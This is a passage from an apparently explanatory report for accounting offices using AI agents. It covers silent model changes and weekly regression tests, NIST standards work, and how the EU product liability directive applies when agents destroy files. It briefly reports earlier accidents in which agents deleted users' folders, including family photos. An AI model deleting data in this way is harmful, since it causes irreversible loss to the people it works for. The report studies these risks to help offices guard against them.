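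The office may not know that the model has changed. In the August accident, the harness switched models in the middle of a session. The log should record the exact model used for every request, and the harness should stop if that model differs from the one in the case. Suppliers can also update a model without changing its name. To detect this, the office can keep 50 past documents that the agent has filed correctly many times and rerun them each week on a copy. If a new model misfiles 5% of such documents, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 will be misfiled.

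If a product's model changes every two weeks, the product could spend more time in testing than in use. The office should prefer a supplier that lets it keep one model version for several months and announces changes in advance. Security updates are an exception, because delaying them leaves known flaws open. The office can install them at once and pause the job until it has repeated the relevant tests.

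### Guidance from NIST and ISO

NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists its priorities as industry standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The international bodies ISO/IEC and IEEE are also developing AI standards, according to Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*.

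Guidance on monitoring is still at an early stage. In March, NIST (2026) summarised three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release and recorded repeated calls for more guidance. It has since announced plans to update its main guide to incident response, possibly adding a part on malfunctions and other unintended actions. That part would be the most relevant to ordinary mistakes such as misread invoices. These NIST publications cover identity, monitoring and incidents but don't set error thresholds, so an office still has to choose its own.

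### Who is responsible for lost files

The accidents described earlier could be blamed on either the agents or their users. Some users had no proper backup or had given the agent full access without a sandbox. A backup also protects against disk failure and theft, and only the user can decide which files are worth the cost of a second copy.

The case against the makers is that they chose what the agent could do by default. They receive reports from thousands of users, while each user learns about a danger only after losing something. A safer default protects everyone, including people who have never heard of a junction. Companies that offer agents to people who don't program can't reasonably expect those users to supervise every command.

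The two failures also cause different parts of the harm, since the agent deletes the folder and the missing backup can make the deletion permanent. It therefore seems fair to hold the maker responsible for an unsafe deletion and the user for some of the harm from being unable to reverse it. An accounting office should bear a larger share than a family with holiday photos, because it looks after other people's records.

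The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) will soon settle part of this dispute. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Someone harmed by a defective product must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect after an obvious malfunction.

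The directive covers the destruction or corruption of personal data, including the cost of recovering it, but it excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses it privately. The table shows how these rules apply to losses like those in this report.

| Loss | Can the owner claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| An agent destroys 15 years of family photos | Yes, if the product was defective and the owner can't get the photos back at no cost |
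| An agent destroys a folder of client accounts | No, the data are professional |
| The office pays a supplier too much because of a wrong total | No, purely financial losses don't qualify |
| A client sees another client's tax return | No, but data protection law may apply |

Several provisions favour a family that has lost its photos. A warning doesn't make a defective product safe, so telling users to "monitor their work closely" wouldn't by itself protect the maker. Foreseeable misuse includes lapses of concentration, which might cover a user who clicks "allow" without reading. The maker also remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce. The European Parliament and Council ruled out contract terms that limit this liability towards the injured person.

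A court can still reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. The directive's example is someone who negligently fails to install an update. It mentions backups only to explain that a person who can restore the data at no cost may have no loss to claim. Courts will therefore have to decide whether keeping no backup counts as fault.

The new rules are due to apply from 9 December 2026, and only to products that come onto the market or into service after that date, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). A substantial update could bring an older product under them. National laws may be late. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June only Hungary had adopted the necessary legislation. In the UK, the Law Commission has proposed similar treatment for software, but its consultation runs until January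 2027.

The directive leaves gaps that the separate AI Liability Directive might have filled, but the European Commission withdrew that proposal in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Recent incidents involving agents have revived the debate, and Stanciuc reported in October that EU lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back (2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

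For now, an accounting office that loses client files must rely on its contract with the supplier, its insurance and other national law. Some contracts put the loss on the customer. JPMorgan, for example, leaves its customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Before the first unattended run, the office should find out who pays if the agent destroys files, whether the supplier will give notice of model changes, and how long the supplier keeps logs that could show what happened. It should also ask its insurer whether the policy covers damage by an AI agent, since clients will expect the office to take responsibility for their records whatever the supplier's contract says.
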